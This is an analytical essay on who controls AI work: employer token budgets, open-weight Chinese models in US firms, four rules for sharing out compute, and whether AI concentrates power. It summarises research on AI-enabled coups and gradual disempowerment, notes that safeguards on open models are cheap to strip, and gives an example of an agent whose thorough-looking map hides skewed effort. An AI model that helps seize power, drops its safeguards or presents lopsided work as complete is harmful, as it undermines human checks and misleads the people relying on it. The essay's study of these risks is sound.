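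Employers control AI mainly through money. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend $300 a day on tokens. At the hourly costs in the physics test, that buys about 19 hours of GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort or 100 hours of GPT-6.1 Sol. Equal allowances are easy to run, but an engineer with an urgent job may use one up by noon while a colleague spends $5. A shared budget solves this but requires someone to judge requests. Strict limits also tempt people to use private accounts, where the employer can't see what happens to its data.

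Within the budget, users choose the goal and agents choose most of the details, which can together change the goal. For example, an official might ask an agent to find the lead pipes that endanger the most children. Streets with digital records are easier to check, so the agent spends 80% of its time on them, although half of the city's children live on streets with paper records. The finished map looks thorough, but an official who compares the agent's time on each street with the number of children there will notice the imbalance and can redirect the agent without reading all its work.

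### What changes when people can download the model

Developers lose much of their control when they publish a model's weights. Anyone with suitable chips can then run the model, change it and pass on copies. The developer can't switch those copies off, cap their use or see what they are doing.

In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies that use such models from China. The report is useful but has an obvious position. The committees' Republican chairmen wrote it, and the House Select Committee on China announced it in *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) under a headline saying that China is trying to get US companies "addicted". The state-run newspaper Global Times, in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), had already quoted Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it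 would raise costs for American businesses.

In IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb says it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers. Each day, Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash says it has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid the developers, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely businesses use these models.

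The chairmen compare the models with Huawei network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that a downloaded model is harder to trace, because people can rename it and build it into other products. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. A June report by the think tank CNAS (2026) also warns that widespread use of Chinese AI gives the Chinese government leverage.

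However, a developer has little leverage over a company that already has a copy of its model. Alibaba can't turn off the Qwen models on Airbnb's servers, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because of an order to Anthropic. By the refusal test, the American models were the less secure supply that month. Chinese developers still control future versions, and the House report notes that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. A downloaded model may also contain security flaws or biases that ordinary tests miss. These risks are reasons to test the models and keep a replacement ready, and they apply to some extent to models from any country.

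Open weights also limit how long other developers can keep dangerous capabilities from the public by withholding their models. According to the House report, an American developer found in September 2026 that a new open model from the Chinese company Zhipu was about as good at building cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld five months earlier. Removing the safeguards from such a model costs a few thousand dollars of compute. The usual gap is somewhat longer, with Chinese models trailing American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to an Epoch AI finding cited in Mahmood (2026).

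A developer that withholds a dangerous ability gives people perhaps half a year to prepare. According to federal investigations cited in the House report, Chinese developers have shortened that time partly by using fake accounts to collect answers from American models. The November chip rule could lengthen it again by making the next Chinese models harder to train, but the rule does not affect models that people have already downloaded.

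### Four ways to share out AI work

Nobody designed this system as a whole, but it combines a few basic rules for deciding who gets AI work.

| Rule | Favours | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | Uses that earn money soon, and people who already have it | Ignores benefits to people who can't pay and harm to people who aren't involved |
| Developer's choice | The developer's own research, its partners, and uses it considers safe | Outsiders can't check the reasons, and the developer has its own interests |
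| Political decision | Security, and whatever matters to voters or officials | Sudden reversals, favouritism, slow procedures |
| Equal entitlement | People who would otherwise get nothing | Shares too small for large projects, and hours for people who don't need them |

Allocating computing power by price doesn't require anyone to know everyone's plans, and high prices encourage companies to build more chips. But willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need. A parent who earns $20,000 a year and would give up 1% of it to find out whether the family's pipe is lead can bid $200. A trader who earns $2 million and would give up 0.1% of it for slightly better forecasts can bid $2,000. The trader wins, even though the parent offers ten times as large a share of their income.

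A developer can correct some of this through its own choices, for example by giving defenders early access to a dangerous model. This works best when the developer understands a risk that buyers would ignore, and worst when it competes with its customers, because it can then keep the best model for itself and cite safety as the reason.

Political decisions are the only ones in the table that people can vote on. But officials may decide first and explain later, as they did in June, and foreigners who depend on the same models have no vote. Political control is probably best for a short list of purposes too dangerous to sell at any price, because officials would struggle to rank millions of ordinary tasks.

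Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested a form of equal entitlement in 2024, in which everybody would receive a share of an AI system's computing power to use, sell or donate. If the 33 to 171 million agents estimated earlier were divided equally among 8.2 billion people, each person would get between 40 minutes and three and a half hours of agent time a week. That would be enough for help with a tax form or a medical question, but a drug company would have to buy hours from thousands of people, and those who most needed cash would sell first.

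Combining several rules therefore seems better than relying on any one. Everyone could have a small free allowance of AI use, the rest could be sold on a market, and the law could ban a few purposes. Developers could still hold a model back, but they would have to publish their reasons and set a date for reviewing the decision. The free allowance would need funding, and the hardest argument would be about which purposes to ban.

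### Whether cheap AI concentrates power

These rules matter more if control over AI also brings control over people. The economist David Autor explains in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024) that information is only an input to decisions. When computers made information abundant, they raised the value of the doctors, lawyers and managers who made the decisions, and they replaced many of the clerks who handled it. The earnings of people with degrees rose steeply. Autor argues that this was the opposite of the vision of Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape. In 2005 Andreessen marvelled that a 14-year-old in Romania had all the information and software needed to apply knowledge freely.

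Autor thinks AI could reverse this by helping people with less training make decisions that only elite experts make now. A nurse with good software might choose treatments that only a doctor may choose today. Autor presents this as achievable but does not predict that it will happen.

The best objection to this hope is Autor's own point that expertise earns a high wage only while it is necessary and scarce. Software that could guide every nurse through a diagnosis would make diagnostic expertise less scarce, and the nurse might soon be unnecessary. Autor wrote when AI was bad at facts and numbers, which gave people with some training an obvious role. The legal right to decide would still be scarce. In Utah's acne pilot, the state gave that right to a company's AI, with physicians checking it, and nurses gained no new powers. Whether middle-class workers get to make these decisions therefore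 depends heavily on who receives the licences.

Others expect AI to spread capability widely. In his 2025 essay "Power to the people", the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that chatbots helped individuals first, whereas computers and the internet began with governments and large organisations and reached ordinary people later. At the time, a billionaire could not buy a much better chatbot than anyone else. Downloadable models strengthen the argument because they give any small business access to last year's best abilities.

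However, money can now buy far more AI work, even if everyone has the same model. For $20, the price of a typical monthly subscription, someone could run GPT-6 Astra at the rate in the physics test for about an hour and a quarter. A company with $10 million could run more than seventy such agents all year. How much this matters depends on the purpose. A person who wants to repair a boiler benefits from good advice no matter what others have. A tenant in a legal dispute may be worse off than before if the landlord can afford a hundred times as many agents.

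A third group worries about people losing the power to refuse. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could strike, resign or leak documents. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) that a small group could seize power more easily if AI systems did the work of these people. If an illegal plan needs twenty people and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If AI systems replace all but three of them, that chance falls to 14%.

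"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence through many reasonable decisions, without anyone plotting it. Each company replaces workers with cheaper AI, and governments come to depend on tax revenue from AI instead of from wages. Governments then have less reason to educate people or listen to them.

The strongest reply is that AI has so far replaced only some of the people whose cooperation matters. Someone still has to dig the trench, approve the drug and run the chip factory, and any of the parties in the first table can refuse. Developers also compete, so a customer turned away by one can often go to another. Institutions matter too, as in Norway, where citizens still vote governments out of office even though the state receives a great deal of money from oil.

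This reply is convincing about the next few years in most areas of life, but it has two weaknesses. First, a coup would require AI to replace only enough of the soldiers and officials who might resist, not the people who dig trenches. Second, the parties in the table restrain each other only if different people control them. Google, for example, designs AI chips, rents out computing power, develops Gemini, and runs a browser and an app store. If one company or government controls most of the levels, a user it refuses may have nobody else to ask.

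Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and that independent experts check them for secret loyalties. Governments could add a simpler protection by requiring several people who answer to different superiors to approve any police or military action by AI agents. This would slow those actions somewhat, but it would deliberately keep human cooperation as a bottleneck where a refusal matters most.
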